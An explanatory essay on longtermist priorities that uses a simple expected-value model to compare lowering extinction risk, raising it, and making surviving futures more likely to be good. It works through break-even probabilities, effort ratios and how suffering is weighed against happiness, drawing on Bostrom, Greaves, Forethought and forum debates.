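# Reducing Existential Risk or Making Bad Futures Less Likely: When Each Policy Is Best

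## The three policies and the outcomes they affect

The value of the long-term future depends on whether civilisation survives and on how good the future is if it does. A donor who cares about the very long run can spend money on either. One policy is to lower the risk of extinction, for instance by paying for surveys of dangerous asteroids. A second is to leave that risk unchanged and make bad futures less likely relative to good ones, for instance by working to prevent a world dictatorship that could never be removed. A third, in principle, is to raise the risk of extinction, which would make sense only if the future that extinction cuts off were, on balance, worse than nothing. Ruling out this third policy at the start would mean assuming that survival is good in expectation, which the donor does not yet know.

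The usual way to compare such policies is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one health programme is certain to save 10 lives, while another has a 20% chance of saving 100 and otherwise saves nobody. Their expected values are 10 and 20 (0.2 × 100), so the second programme ranks higher even though it will probably save nobody. Many people dislike that result. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) still uses expected value in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, but notes that anyone who prefers a different theory of choice under uncertainty can substitute their own measure.

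The probabilities in these sums are judgements based on the evidence available at the time. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the first atomic test as an example. Some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but nobody could be sure then, so Bostrom holds that the test carried a real risk.

### Three outcomes

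For this choice, it helps to sort possible futures into three groups. In the first, Earth-originating civilisation ends early and leaves a future of about zero value. The probability of this is the extinction risk, x, so the probability of survival is s = 1 − x. In the other two, civilisation survives, and the future is good if its total value is above zero and bad if it is below. The probability of a good future, given survival, is p. Good futures have an average value of g and bad ones an average value of −b, where g and b are both positive. These averages are weighted by how likely each future is, and g covers every good future from the barely tolerable to the magnificent.

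The table sets this out with numbers chosen purely for illustration: x = 20%, p = 75%, g = 100 and b = 40.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Contribution in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large future | x | about 0 | 20% × 0 = 0 |
| Good future | s × p | g | 60% × 100 = 60 |
| Bad future | s × (1 − p) | −b | 20% × −40 = −8 |

The quantity that matters most is the value of survival, K, which is the expected value of the future given that civilisation survives:

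K = pg − (1 − p)b

In the illustration, K is 75 − 10 = 65. The expected value of the whole prospect is s × K, or 0.8 × 65 = 52, which matches the total of the table's last column. Lowering extinction risk raises s and raising it lowers s, but neither changes K. Shifting moves probability from bad surviving futures to good ones while x stays fixed, so it raises K without changing s.

Zero on this scale is the value of what remains if civilisation ends early. Greaves similarly measures the value of humanity's future as the difference between having it and having humanity die out at once and painlessly. Happy aliens whom we never meet don't count, since they would be just as happy either way. x covers the loss of a large future, whether or not *Homo sapiens* survives. If humans died out and machines they had made filled the galaxy with sentient beings, there would still be a large future, which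 might be good or bad. If a nuclear war left a few survivors permanently at subsistence level, people would still exist, but the value of what remained would be close to zero compared with g, so that outcome counts under x.

### Extinction risk and existential risk

Writers on this subject more often discuss existential risk, which is a broader concept. Bostrom defined it as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such outcomes into four kinds. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on but never reaches the technologically enhanced "posthuman" stage. In a shriek, an advanced civilisation achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, for example under a stable and intolerant world government. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation slowly and irrevocably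 loses the things we value. Bangs are what x measures. But shrieks are futures in which civilisation survives, and Bostrom allowed that the worst version of one of them, a world remade to suit a single selfish mind running on a computer, might be "worse than worthless", which would make it a bad future in the notation above.

So "reduce existential risk" can mean making an early end less likely, which lowers x, or making a permanent dictatorship less likely if civilisation survives, which leaves x unchanged and raises p. The difference matters mainly to someone who has to choose between the two kinds of work rather than fund both, because lowering x makes every kind of surviving future more probable, including the bad kind. From here on, reducing extinction risk means lowering x without changing the mix of surviving futures, so p, g and b all stay the same. Few real projects have only that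 effect, and one that changes both x and p is partly each policy.

The two sets of terms also classify mediocre futures differently. A permanent society that is pleasant enough but achieves a hundredth of what was possible is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, but a good future in the three-outcome picture because its total value is above zero.

Greaves surveys competing definitions of existential catastrophe, starting with the simplest, human extinction. She objects that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down, so only a premature end can be the catastrophe. She also argues that the survival of our particular species doesn't matter, because successors with our intelligence and capacity for well-being could carry on just as well. Her revised definition, the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient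 life, is close to what x measures. She still thinks it is too narrow, because it excludes other outcomes that people in the field worry about, such as a permanent totalitarian regime or climate change so extreme that Earth can never again support anything like its present population.

Wider definitions, such as Bostrom's, usually refer to lost potential. Greaves tests this idea on a world dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling and will otherwise last until humans die out. If "potential" means the best that could still happen, humanity has lost none of it, because the best future still possible is as good as before. That conclusion is plainly wrong, so Greaves weighs outcomes by their probability. She defines an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value, measured against the loss that immediate, painless extinction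 would cause. She would accept either 90% or 50% of that loss as the threshold.

This yardstick works only if extinction is a loss. Suppose the expected value of the future is −10 and the threshold is one half, so that an event is an existential catastrophe if it loses more than −5. Extinction would raise the total to zero, which is a loss of −10, so it would not qualify. An event that changes nothing would qualify, because it loses 0, which is more than −5.

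Greaves acknowledges the dependence. She assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says that anyone who denies this will need another benchmark. People might deny it because they put far more weight on suffering than on happiness, or because they think humans harm other species so much that early human extinction would be a net gain. How bad extinction would be is also unclear on "person-affecting" views, which, roughly, judge outcomes by how they affect particular people rather than by total well-being. A donor who hasn't settled whether K is positive can't start from the concept of existential catastrophe, because that concept already assumes an answer.

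An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes s-risks that are by-products of some large project, those that powerful agents intend, and those that arise through natural processes. The term covers outcomes missing from older discussion, which, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), tends to treat extinction and utopia as the only two possibilities.

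S-risks and bad futures overlap but are not the same. A future could contain more suffering than Earth has ever seen and still have positive total value if it also contained enough happiness, at least if happiness can make up for suffering. An s-risk also need not be permanent. Greaves imagines a case, which she grants is unrealistic, in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in unrelieved torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from extinction, but it does not last, and she suggests that one might leave such a case out of the definition of existential catastrophe for that reason. The Alignment Forum entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* therefore goes a little too far in classing s-risks in general as existential risks on Bostrom's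 definition. The three-outcome picture needs no special rule for such cases, because the torment counts toward the future's total value along with everything that comes after it. If the torment outweighs the rest, the future is bad.

### Maxipok

Bostrom closed his 2002 paper by proposing Maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He argued that reducing existential risks should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole, because the combined probability of these risks is substantial (he thought any figure under 25% would be misguided) and the loss from an existential disaster is enormous. He also worried that moral effort goes into projects that feel good but accomplish little.

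He did not offer it as an absolute principle, and he distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will remain whatever we do, so the worst case is always impending extinction, and under maximin we should all just enjoy ourselves now.

Maxipok sorts outcomes into okay and not okay, and counts both extinction and a permanent bad future as not okay. This would do little harm if every disaster were worth about zero. But if some futures in which humanity survives are worth less than zero, the donor has to compare them with extinction, and maxipok doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose a project turns one percentage point of extinction risk into one percentage point of permanent dystopia. The chance of an okay outcome stays the same, so maxipok gives no reason to object, even though expected value falls by 0.01 × b.

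Lowering x while the mix of futures stays the same raises a related problem. In the illustration above, cutting extinction risk from 20% to 10% raises the chance of a good future from 60% to 67.5% and the chance of a bad one from 20% to 22.5%. If all the good futures count as okay, Maxipok counts the 7.5-point gain but not the 2.5-point rise in the chance of a bad future. The tradeoff is worth making only if p is above a break-even level, which Maxipok does not provide.

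Bostrom wrote that his definition of bangs implicitly assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. He was discussing the idea that humanity might one day choose to stop reproducing, and remarked that if it really were better not to exist, such an ending should not count as a disaster. In the present notation, the assumption is roughly that K is not negative.

The rule can misfire even when every surviving future is good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a critique of Maxipok from a research organisation, has an example in which the world's governments must decide whether to unite. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in a more authoritarian and less diverse society, worth 5% less at all future times. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, the choice is between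 99 in expectation and a certain 95. Maxipok favours the 95, because a loss of 5% is not drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe. (Bostrom's rule has more going for it if futures are nearly all-or-nothing in value, which is a dispute of its own.)

Forethought also formulates a narrower rule, Max-PS, which is to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. Following it means only lowering x. It would be the natural rule for someone who believed that only extinction permanently affects the future. Forethought rejects that belief. Even for someone who held it, and therefore thought shifting impossible, maximising survival would make sense only if K were above zero.

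### What the decision needs

The donor first needs to decide how bad a bad future (b) is compared with how good a good one (g) is. This is mostly an ethical question, and people who agree on every fact can still answer it very differently. The donor then needs to estimate p, the chance that a surviving future is good, which is mostly a matter of prediction. Together, these two judgments determine whether K is positive or negative and how large it is relative to g.

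The donor then has to ask how much a given sum would change x, and how much it would change p if spent on shifting instead. The present level of x also matters, because a risk that is already small leaves little to remove, and shifting helps only in worlds that survive. Finally, the donor has to consider how confident they are in K. A donor who knows that K is slightly above zero should act differently from one who thinks it might be hugely positive or hugely negative, even if the average is the same in both cases.

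## Calculating which policy is best

To compare the policies, a donor needs to know how much a one-percentage-point increase in s would raise sK, the chance of survival times the value of survival, and how much the same increase in p would raise it.

### What a point is worth

K does not depend on s, so an extra percentage point of survival probability adds 0.01 × K. In the earlier illustration (x = 20%, p = 75%, g = 100, b = 40), K is 65, so the gain is 0.65. Three-quarters of the extra point goes to good futures, which adds 0.75, and the other quarter goes to bad futures, which subtracts 0.10.

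Raising p by one percentage point turns some bad futures into good ones, and each change from −b to g gains g + b. This matters only if civilisation survives, so the expected gain is 0.01 × s(g + b). In the illustration, the gain is 0.01 × 0.8 × 140 = 1.12, which is more than the gain from raising the probability of survival by one percentage point.

A point of survival can also be worth less than nothing. K is zero when pg equals (1 − p)b, and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

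p* = b/(g + b)

With g = 100 and b = 40, p* is 40/140, or about 29%. If g and b are equal, p* is 50%. If b is nine times g, as someone who gives great weight to suffering might think, p* is 90%. Equivalently, survival is worth having when the odds of a good future, p/(1 − p), are higher than b/g. In the illustration the odds are 3 to 1, and they only need to exceed 0.4 to 1.

Writing K in terms of p* gives K = (g + b)(p − p*), so the expected value of the whole prospect is

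sK = s(g + b)(p − p*)

Lowering x therefore helps only if p is above p*, and raising x helps only if p is below it. Shifting helps whatever p is, because s and g + b are always positive, and the value of a shifted point doesn't depend on p. An optimist who thinks p is 90% and a pessimist who thinks it is 40% may disagree about whether to pay for asteroid surveys, but if they agree on s, g and b, they put the same value on a shifted point.

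The phrase "the value of the future" has more than one meaning in this literature. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* uses it for the value of continued human existence given that humanity survives, which is close to K. Other writers use it for something like sK, which falls as extinction risk rises even if K stays the same.

The derivation assumes, as stipulated earlier, that lowering x leaves the mix of surviving futures unchanged. Pettigrew, in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes this as an assumption a longtermist might make. If the futures rescued from extinction have a different chance q of being good, raising the probability of survival is instead worth (g + b)(q − p*) per unit of probability. If g = b = 1, then p* = 0.5, and one percentage point of survival adds 0.008 when q =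 0.9 and 0.002 when q = 0.6. When q is below 0.5, it does harm, even if most of the futures that would have survived anyway are good.

In a comment on OscarD's *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* (2024), Vasco Grilo raised a more radical doubt. He thinks lowering the probability of near-term extinction mostly raises the probability of futures only slightly better than extinction, much as a pen missing from a desk is probably somewhere nearby. If so, reducing extinction risk by a percentage point is worth almost nothing. OscarD replied that the natural default is to spread that probability over all the other futures, and that departing from this default requires an argument specific to the case. The default seems right for a hazard like an asteroid, because deflecting it leaves the rest of the world unchanged. It is less convincing for a war that a badly run world narrowly avoids, because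 that world is still badly run afterwards.

### Adding effort

A point of survival might cost ten times as much as a point of p, or a tenth as much. Suppose one unit of effort, say a million dollars, buys either a points of survival or c points of p. Spending it on survival gains a(g + b)(p − p*), and spending it on shifting gains cs(g + b), with both figures in hundredths. The factor g + b appears in both, so it cancels. Let a′ be the number of points by which the same effort could raise extinction risk, which need not equal a. Then:

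- Lowering x is best when a(p − p*) is greater than cs.
- Raising x is best when a′(p* − p) is greater than cs.
- Shifting is best when neither holds, apart from exact ties.

Because of this cancellation, the size of the future doesn't affect which policy is best. Doubling both g and b doubles the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. The ratio b/g does affect the ranking, through p*. Size also matters when comparing the three policies with something else, such as a malaria charity. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, by the philosopher Ord, reaches a similar result in a model that tracks humanity's value over time. It compares reducing existential risk with an "enhancement", a permanent proportional improvement in the future. The future's duration and average value appear in both formulas, so the comparison depends only on the two percentages.

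The first condition requires more than a positive K. If p is barely above p*, lowering extinction risk does some good, but the same money would probably do more elsewhere. Anthis likewise argues, in an essay for the Sentience Institute, that prioritising extinction risk depends on the expected value of survival being highly positive. In the notation here, K has to exceed (c/a) × s(g + b). With the numbers in the illustration, a must be at least about 1.7 times c before asteroid surveys do more good than work against permanent dictatorship, even though K is 65, well above zero.

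Brian Tomasik, a writer on suffering, uses a version of the effort comparison in Reducing Suffering's *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk*. He has mixed feelings about reducing extinction risk because he thinks space colonisation might bring astronomical suffering. But even if he thought survival was good, he would expect much more from promoting the desire to fill space with happiness, because fewer people work on spreading values and values seem easier to change than the chance of extinction. In effect, he claims that c is large compared with a. The algebra can't show whether he is right, and he concedes that factors outside our control may largely determine which values win.

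### One-point changes

The table below ignores effort and gives each policy one point. It uses g = b = 1, so p* is 50%. All the numbers are illustrative.

| s | p | Lower x by one point | Raise x by one point | Raise p by one point | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | +0.008 | −0.008 | +0.016 | Shifting |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | +0.016 | Shifting |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.002 | +0.002 | +0.016 | Shifting |
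| 0.2 | 0.95 | +0.009 | −0.009 | +0.004 | Lowering x |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.008 | +0.008 | +0.004 | Raising x |

When survival is 80% likely, shifting is the better policy in all three rows, even the one in which nine out of ten surviving futures are good. In that row, lowering x would have to be more than twice as easy as shifting, point for point, to be the better policy. At p = 0.4 the future has negative expected value, but raising extinction risk would still have to be more than eight times as easy as shifting to be the better response.

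The last two rows look different because s is low. If four worlds in five end early, raising p by a point can make a difference only in the one in five that survives. Raising the chance of survival by a point doesn't have this limitation, because it adds surviving worlds.

Lowering x by one percentage point is better than shifting by one percentage point only if s is less than p − p*. Since p is at most 1, p − p* is at most g/(g + b), which is one half when good and bad futures are equally large. In that case, lowering x can be better only if extinction is more likely than not. The limit is higher if bad futures are small compared with good ones. For example, if b is a ninth of g, then p* is 10%, and when p is 95%, lowering x is better whenever s is below 85%.

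Another way of counting is even less favourable to survival work. A point of p is a point *given survival*, so at s = 0.8 it moves only 0.8 points of overall probability from bad to good. A project that moved a full point of overall probability would gain 0.01 × (g + b). This is always more than 0.01 × K, because K can never be larger than g, so shifting is always better when counted this way. The two measures differ by a factor of s, so anyone comparing published estimates needs to check which one a "one-point reduction in bad futures" refers to.

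The best policy can change as the work succeeds. In the fourth row, s is 0.2 and p is 0.95. As survival work raises s, each increase in p becomes more valuable, because more worlds survive to benefit from it. Once s passes 0.45, which is p − p*, shifting does more good than survival work for the same effort. A small donor will never raise s enough to notice this change. A government might, and should expect to divide its money between survival work and shifting.

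### Points or proportions

Comparing the policies by the share of each problem they remove, rather than by percentage points, can change the ranking. With s = 0.8 and p = 0.9 again, removing a tenth of extinction risk lowers x from 20% to 18%. This adds two points of survival at 0.008 each, a gain of 0.016. Removing a tenth of bad futures lowers their share of surviving futures from 10% to 9%, which raises p by one point and also gains 0.016. The two policies are therefore equally good by this measure, although shifting is twice as good per percentage point.

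If p is 0.95, the ranking reverses when we compare proportions instead of percentage points. Raising survival by one point gains 0.009 and raising p by one point gains 0.016, so shifting is ahead. But cutting extinction risk by a tenth is still a two-point change, which gains 0.018, while cutting bad futures by a tenth is now only a half-point change, which gains 0.008. In general, comparing proportions favors lowering x when x(p − p*) is greater than s(1 − p), which is the effort condition with a set to x and c set to 1 − p. Comparing proportions therefore assumes that the same money removes the same share of either problem, whatever its size.

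Comparing equal proportions instead of equal percentage points favours whichever problem has more left to fix, so it does not always help survival work. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), survival is 80% likely, and a surviving future has an expected value of 10% of the best feasible one. Raising that value by one point is worth 8 times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point. Removing 1% of the shortfall in value is worth 36 times as much as removing 1% of the risk to survival, because the shortfall is 90 points and the risk is 20. In the example with p = 0.9, the shortfall in p was only 10 points.

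Forethought prefers proportions because they fit a standard way of ranking causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, which suits a donor choosing between whole fields before looking at any projects. Removing one percentage point halves a 2% risk but cuts a 40% risk by only a fortieth, and few people would expect those to cost the same. Assuming that equal money removes an equal share of each risk is also crude, but usually less crude than assuming it removes an equal number of points.

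For a particular project, points are better. If the donor estimates that a detection network would cut x from 20% to 19.5%, that half-point reduction is worth half of 0.01 × K, and no assumption about the rest of the field is needed. It is a mistake to mix the two measures by estimating a and c in points from real projects and then adding a bonus to the larger problem for its size, because the size has already affected how many points those projects could achieve.

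Ord uses a third measure, the percentage by which an action raises the expected value of the whole future. If near-term existential risk is 20%, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point multiplies the future's expected value by 81/80, a rise of 1.25%. At p = 0.9 in the table, shifting one point of probability raises K from 0.80 to 0.82, a rise of 2.5%, so shifting is again twice as good as reducing risk. Percentages are useful for improvements that don't change probabilities, such as making every good future slightly better. They stop working as K approaches zero. At p = 0.5, shifting one point raises K from 0 to 0.02, so the percentage rise is undefined. Below that, K is negative, and expressing improvements as percentages makes sign errors easy.

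MacAskill objects in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* that the 20% existential risk does not imply an 80% chance of survival, because an existential catastrophe need not be extinction. Ord values the future after a catastrophe at roughly zero, and argues that little changes even if it is really worth up to a tenth of what was lost. That approximation fails for a permanent dystopia worth −b, which the formulas here count under p, not x.

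### The regions on a chart

The three conditions can be shown on one chart, with s on the horizontal axis and p on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Two straight lines start at p* on the left-hand edge. One rises to the right with a slope of c/a, and lowering x is best above it. The other falls to the right with a slope of c/a′, and raising x is best below it. Shifting is best between the two lines.

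The wedge where shifting is best is thin at the left, where survival is unlikely, and widens to the right. If g = b and all the policies take equal effort, the lines reach the top and bottom of the chart at s = 0.5, so shifting is best throughout the right half. If lowering x takes less effort, the upper line is flatter and the region above it is larger. The next table gives the value of p above which lowering x is best, again with p* at 50%.

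| a/c | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

If survival work is five times as effective per unit as shifting, a donor who thinks survival is 80% likely should prefer it whenever p is above 66%. If it is ten times as effective, the threshold is close to break-even, so the sign of K nearly determines which policy is best. Subtracting each threshold from 1 and replacing a/c with a′/c gives the thresholds for raising x. With a ratio of five and s = 0.8, p would have to be below 34%. A larger b raises p*, which moves the whole pattern up the chart.

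The lines are straight only if a and c stay the same across the chart, and near the edges they can't. At s = 1 there is no extinction risk left to remove, and at p = 1 there are no bad futures left to shift. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, an online essay, describes another problem on the left-hand side, where extinction is very likely. The worlds that escape extinction there are probably strange ones, in which a coup or a collapse of civilisation has intervened. They are hard to reason about, and they differ so much that a project which helps in one may do harm in another. For example, giving more power to existing governments might improve the future of a world that survived because its governments were unexpectedly wise, but worsen the future of one that survived because its governments blundered into a war that halted a dangerous technology. The upheaval that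 prevented extinction may also have undone the donor's earlier work.

All three problems lower c when s is low, so the region where lowering x is best is larger than the straight line suggests. The essay allows an exception when survival depends on a single stroke of luck, because the worlds that survive may then be ordinary in every other respect. Its author thinks strange survivals are more likely on most views. That seems reasonable if someone is pessimistic because of how the world is run, but less so if they are worried about a chance event such as a gamma-ray burst.

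A point of survival is worth the same at s = 0.2 as at s = 0.8, because K does not depend on x. Moving left on the chart only makes shifting worth less, so a high extinction risk doesn't make survival work itself more valuable. Nathan Barnard made a related point in reply to OscarD, that the tractability of extinction risk matters rather than its level. OscarD agreed that a high risk isn't always more urgent, but thought bigger risks are usually easier to reduce. That would be a reason to expect a larger value of a on the left of the chart, but it is an empirical guess.

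Another commenter on that post, quoting MacAskill, added that if the risk stays high in every later century, a civilisation that survives this one can expect only a short future. A shorter future reduces g and b. If it reduces them in the same proportion, p* and the choice among the three policies don't change, though all three policies become less valuable.

### Earlier versions of the conditions

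*Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism* (Guthmann, 2022), a short forum post, is the closest published version of these conditions. Guthmann writes the expected value of everything we could ever affect as the probability of survival times the value if we survive, plus the probability of dying times the value if we die. He states that reducing extinction risk has negative expected value if survival is worth less than death, and positive if it is worth more. This is the break-even test, except that Guthmann keeps a separate value for the world after we die, which the notation here sets to zero.

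Guthmann compares the two kinds of work by differentiating with respect to effort. If s′ is the rate at which effort raises the probability of survival, s, and K′ is the rate at which it raises the value of surviving futures, K, then improving the future is more effective when s′K is less than sK′. Substituting a for s′ and c(g + b) for K′ gives the first condition above. The post does not specify how K depends on good and bad futures, so it has no p or p*, and readers cannot tell from it how pessimistic they would have to be before survival work does harm.

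Guthmann's condition also has a small gap. It multiplies s′ by the value of the future, K, which is right when death is worth zero. If death is worth D, a point of survival gains K − D. For example, if K is 10 and other intelligent life would create a future worth 9 after we died out, a point of survival gains 1, a tenth of what the condition implies.

Guthmann says in a footnote that improving the future could be the better policy even if the future is good in expectation, but calls this "a very peculiar situation". The first row of the table suggests it is quite ordinary. With an 80% chance of survival and nine good futures for every bad one, a percentage point of shifting does twice as much good as a percentage point of survival. The situation is peculiar only if shifting is much harder than survival work. Many people do believe that, but their belief is about a and c and doesn't follow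 from the structure of the problem.

The original post referred to existential risk throughout. Michael St. Jules commented that if survival is worth less than death, *increasing* the probability of extinction would plausibly reduce existential risk, since the existential catastrophe is then the surviving future. He added that there may be other ways to reduce existential risks of vast suffering which are also worth pursuing. Guthmann agreed and changed the wording to "extinction risk". The post leaves out the third policy St. Jules raised, increasing the probability of extinction (x). It compares only reducing extinction risk with improving the future. When K is negative, improving the future is always the better of these two, although raising x might do better than either. St. Jules also mentions the usual alternative to raising x, which is shifting.

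Forethought deliberately leaves out the third policy. Its model multiplies the chance of survival by the expected value of surviving futures, and it assumes the second factor is positive, so raising the chance of survival is better than lowering it. OscarD includes the third policy but, instead of a formula, gives three sketches of how likely futures of each value might be. If very bad futures have a significant chance, preventing them or making them less bad looks best. If the main uncertainty is whether the future will be moderately good or astronomically good, making the best outcomes more likely looks best. Preventing extinction looks best when extinction and a moderately good future are both likely and extremely good or bad futures are not.

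The two values g and b obscure OscarD's middle case, in which a moderately good future becomes a magnificent one. This change raises g and leaves p the same. Each unit added to g is worth sp, and each unit taken off b is worth s(1 − p). At s = 0.8 and p = 0.9, with g = 1, making good futures 1% better gains 0.0072, nearly as much as raising survival by a point. If good futures could be a hundred times better, a project with even a slim chance of achieving that could beat anything in the table. Such projects are not shifting as defined here, but like shifting, they raise K and add value only in worlds that survive.

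Most real projects also affect both the chance of extinction and the value of surviving futures. *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum whether the next person or dollar does more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by raising the value of surviving futures, and treated the two as mutually exclusive to make the vote clear. One commenter objected that the same work might be best for both. Avoiding a serious car crash, for example, avoids both the risk of dying and the risk of surviving but being much worse off.

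If a project changes both survival and p, the two effects can be added. Changing survival by a points and p by c points gains about aK + cs(g + b) hundredths, where a and c can each be negative. Pettigrew notes that longtermists might always combine the two kinds of work, so that the package improves on doing nothing in expectation even if survival work alone would not. At s = 0.8 and p = 0.4, raising each by one point gains about 0.014, which is better than doing nothing, although raising p alone would gain 0.016. A project that sounds safe can also turn out not to be worthwhile. At s = 0.8 and p = 0.9, raising survival by one point gains 0.008, as does raising p by half a point. An emergency government that cut extinction risk by one point but made the surviving futures half a point more likely to be bad would therefore gain practically nothing.

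## Weighing bad futures against good ones

The examples so far used made-up values for g and b. The break-even probability, p*, climbs quickly as the ratio b/g grows.

| b/g | p* | Odds of a good future needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1 to 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 99 | 99% | 99 to 1 |

A donor who thinks that 90% of surviving futures are good should want civilisation to survive if a bad future is 4 times as bad as a good one is good, but not if it is 99 times as bad.

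The ratio is the product of two numbers that have to be judged separately. One is a prediction of how much suffering bad futures would contain relative to the happiness in good ones, and the other is an ethical judgement of how much a unit of suffering counts relative to a unit of happiness. If bad futures contain a quarter as much suffering as good futures contain happiness, and suffering has a weight of 4, the ratio is 1. So a donor who thinks suffering matters ten times as much as happiness can't conclude that p* is 91% without also assuming that bad futures contain as much suffering as good ones contain happiness.

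Multiplying works only if good futures are purely happy and bad ones purely miserable. Most would contain some of each, and then the weight also affects which futures count as good. Take three kinds of surviving future, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| Chance, given survival | Happiness | Suffering | Value at weight 1 | Value at weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
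| 30% | 100 | 40 | 60 | −60 |
| 10% | 0 | 50 | −50 | −200 |

At weight 1, p is 90%, p* is 38% and K is 67. At weight 4, the middle row counts as bad, so p drops to 60% while p* rises to 61%, and K is −2. A donor who multiplied b by four but left p and g unchanged would get a K of 52 and miss that K becomes negative. The donor therefore has to choose the weight before estimating p.

### Equal weights

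On the symmetric view, a unit of suffering cancels a unit of happiness and the weight is 1. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which values a population by adding up everyone's welfare (Tarsney and Thomas 2020, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*). The ratio b/g then depends only on how large the two kinds of future are likely to be.

Even this requires a judgement about units, because nobody can measure whether a joy is as intense as a pain. People usually rely on the trades they would accept in their own lives, which suggest that the worst pains are more intense than the best joys. Forethought, in its critique of Maxipok, gives an evolutionary reason to distrust this evidence. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by dying within minutes, but nothing good that happens in a few minutes can improve those chances by a comparable amount. Natural selection therefore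 favoured pain more intense than any joy. Other kinds of mind might have joys as intense as the worst miseries. This argument undercuts the inference from human experience to a high b/g, but it doesn't establish that such joys are possible. Human pain and pleasure would look the same if the worst suffering were more intense than the best joy in every possible mind.

Some people also report extreme joy. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it is to reach a near-best future, quotes him but expresses doubt that he would have made the trade. In straw polls that Forethought describes, people generally turned down a gamble with a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, although simply not wanting to die could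 explain this.

The size of each kind of future also depends on what people aim for. Forethought expects that some future actors will try to maximise the good and that far fewer will try to maximise the bad. If so, most suffering would probably be a by-product of something else, and so would rarely be produced efficiently. A symmetric donor who thought bad futures would on average be a tenth as large as good ones would have a p* of only 9%. A donor who mainly feared a sadist controlling everything would not have this reason to be optimistic about b.

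On some views, a future can be bad even if suffering gets no extra weight. Under critical-level utilitarianism, as Tarsney and Thomas set it out, adding a person improves the world only if that person's welfare is above some level c. If c is 5, a trillion people at welfare 3 make a future worth minus 2 trillion, even if they are all glad to be alive. A donor with this view has to worry about vast populations with mediocre lives as well as futures full of suffering.

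### Extra weight for suffering

Writers on this subject call a moral view downside-focused if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends securing good ones. Which label applies depends on the holder's predictions as well as their values. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness, but expects good futures to be a thousand times larger than bad ones, may well be upside-focused. A symmetric utilitarian who was convinced the future would be dreadful would be downside-focused. A downside-focused donor doesn't have to think that K is negative, since shifting can do more good than survival work even when K is well above zero.

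Most downside-focused people do give suffering extra weight. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) defends this with thought experiments. In one, a traveller can fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or to another planet and give a thousand miserable beings the means to live happily. Many people would help the thousand. Yet the same people would think it terrible to create a million miserable beings, so they seem to think that avoiding new suffering matters a lot, while creating new happiness is optional. If new happy lives have no value at all, g includes only the good in the futures of people who already exist, and b/g becomes enormous.

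That conclusion assumes that new happiness has no value at all, which is hard to state consistently. If creating a person with a decent life is exactly as good as creating nobody, and so is creating the same person with a wonderful life, then the two lives are equally good, which they plainly are not. A weaker position, that new happiness counts for something but less than relief from suffering, avoids this problem. It also leaves g above zero, so a large enough good future still matters a great deal.

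In another thought experiment, you can either die painlessly now or endure the worst possible torture for a week and then enjoy forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual reality. Forty years is about 2,090 weeks, so anyone who chooses to die is in effect giving a week of torture at least 2,000 times the weight of a week of bliss. If the good future had as many weeks of bliss as the bad future had of torture, p* would be above 99.9%.

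Some people would accept the bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that accepting it for yourself doesn't show that one being's happiness can make up for another's agony. You might walk over hot sand to reach the sea and think it worth the pain. But a computer that could run conscious experiences might use 10% of its capacity for moments of burning feet and 90% for moments of pleasant swimming, with no memory or anticipation to connect them. It is much less obvious that the swimming would then be worth the pain, because there would be no single person who had wanted the swim.

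This is a good argument against inferring moral weights directly from personal choices. But it applies equally to a refusal to be tortured, which is also a personal choice. The Center on Long-Term Risk also grants that your judgment of the bargain depends on when you are asked. You would call it a mistake during the week of torture, but might call it worthwhile after years of bliss.

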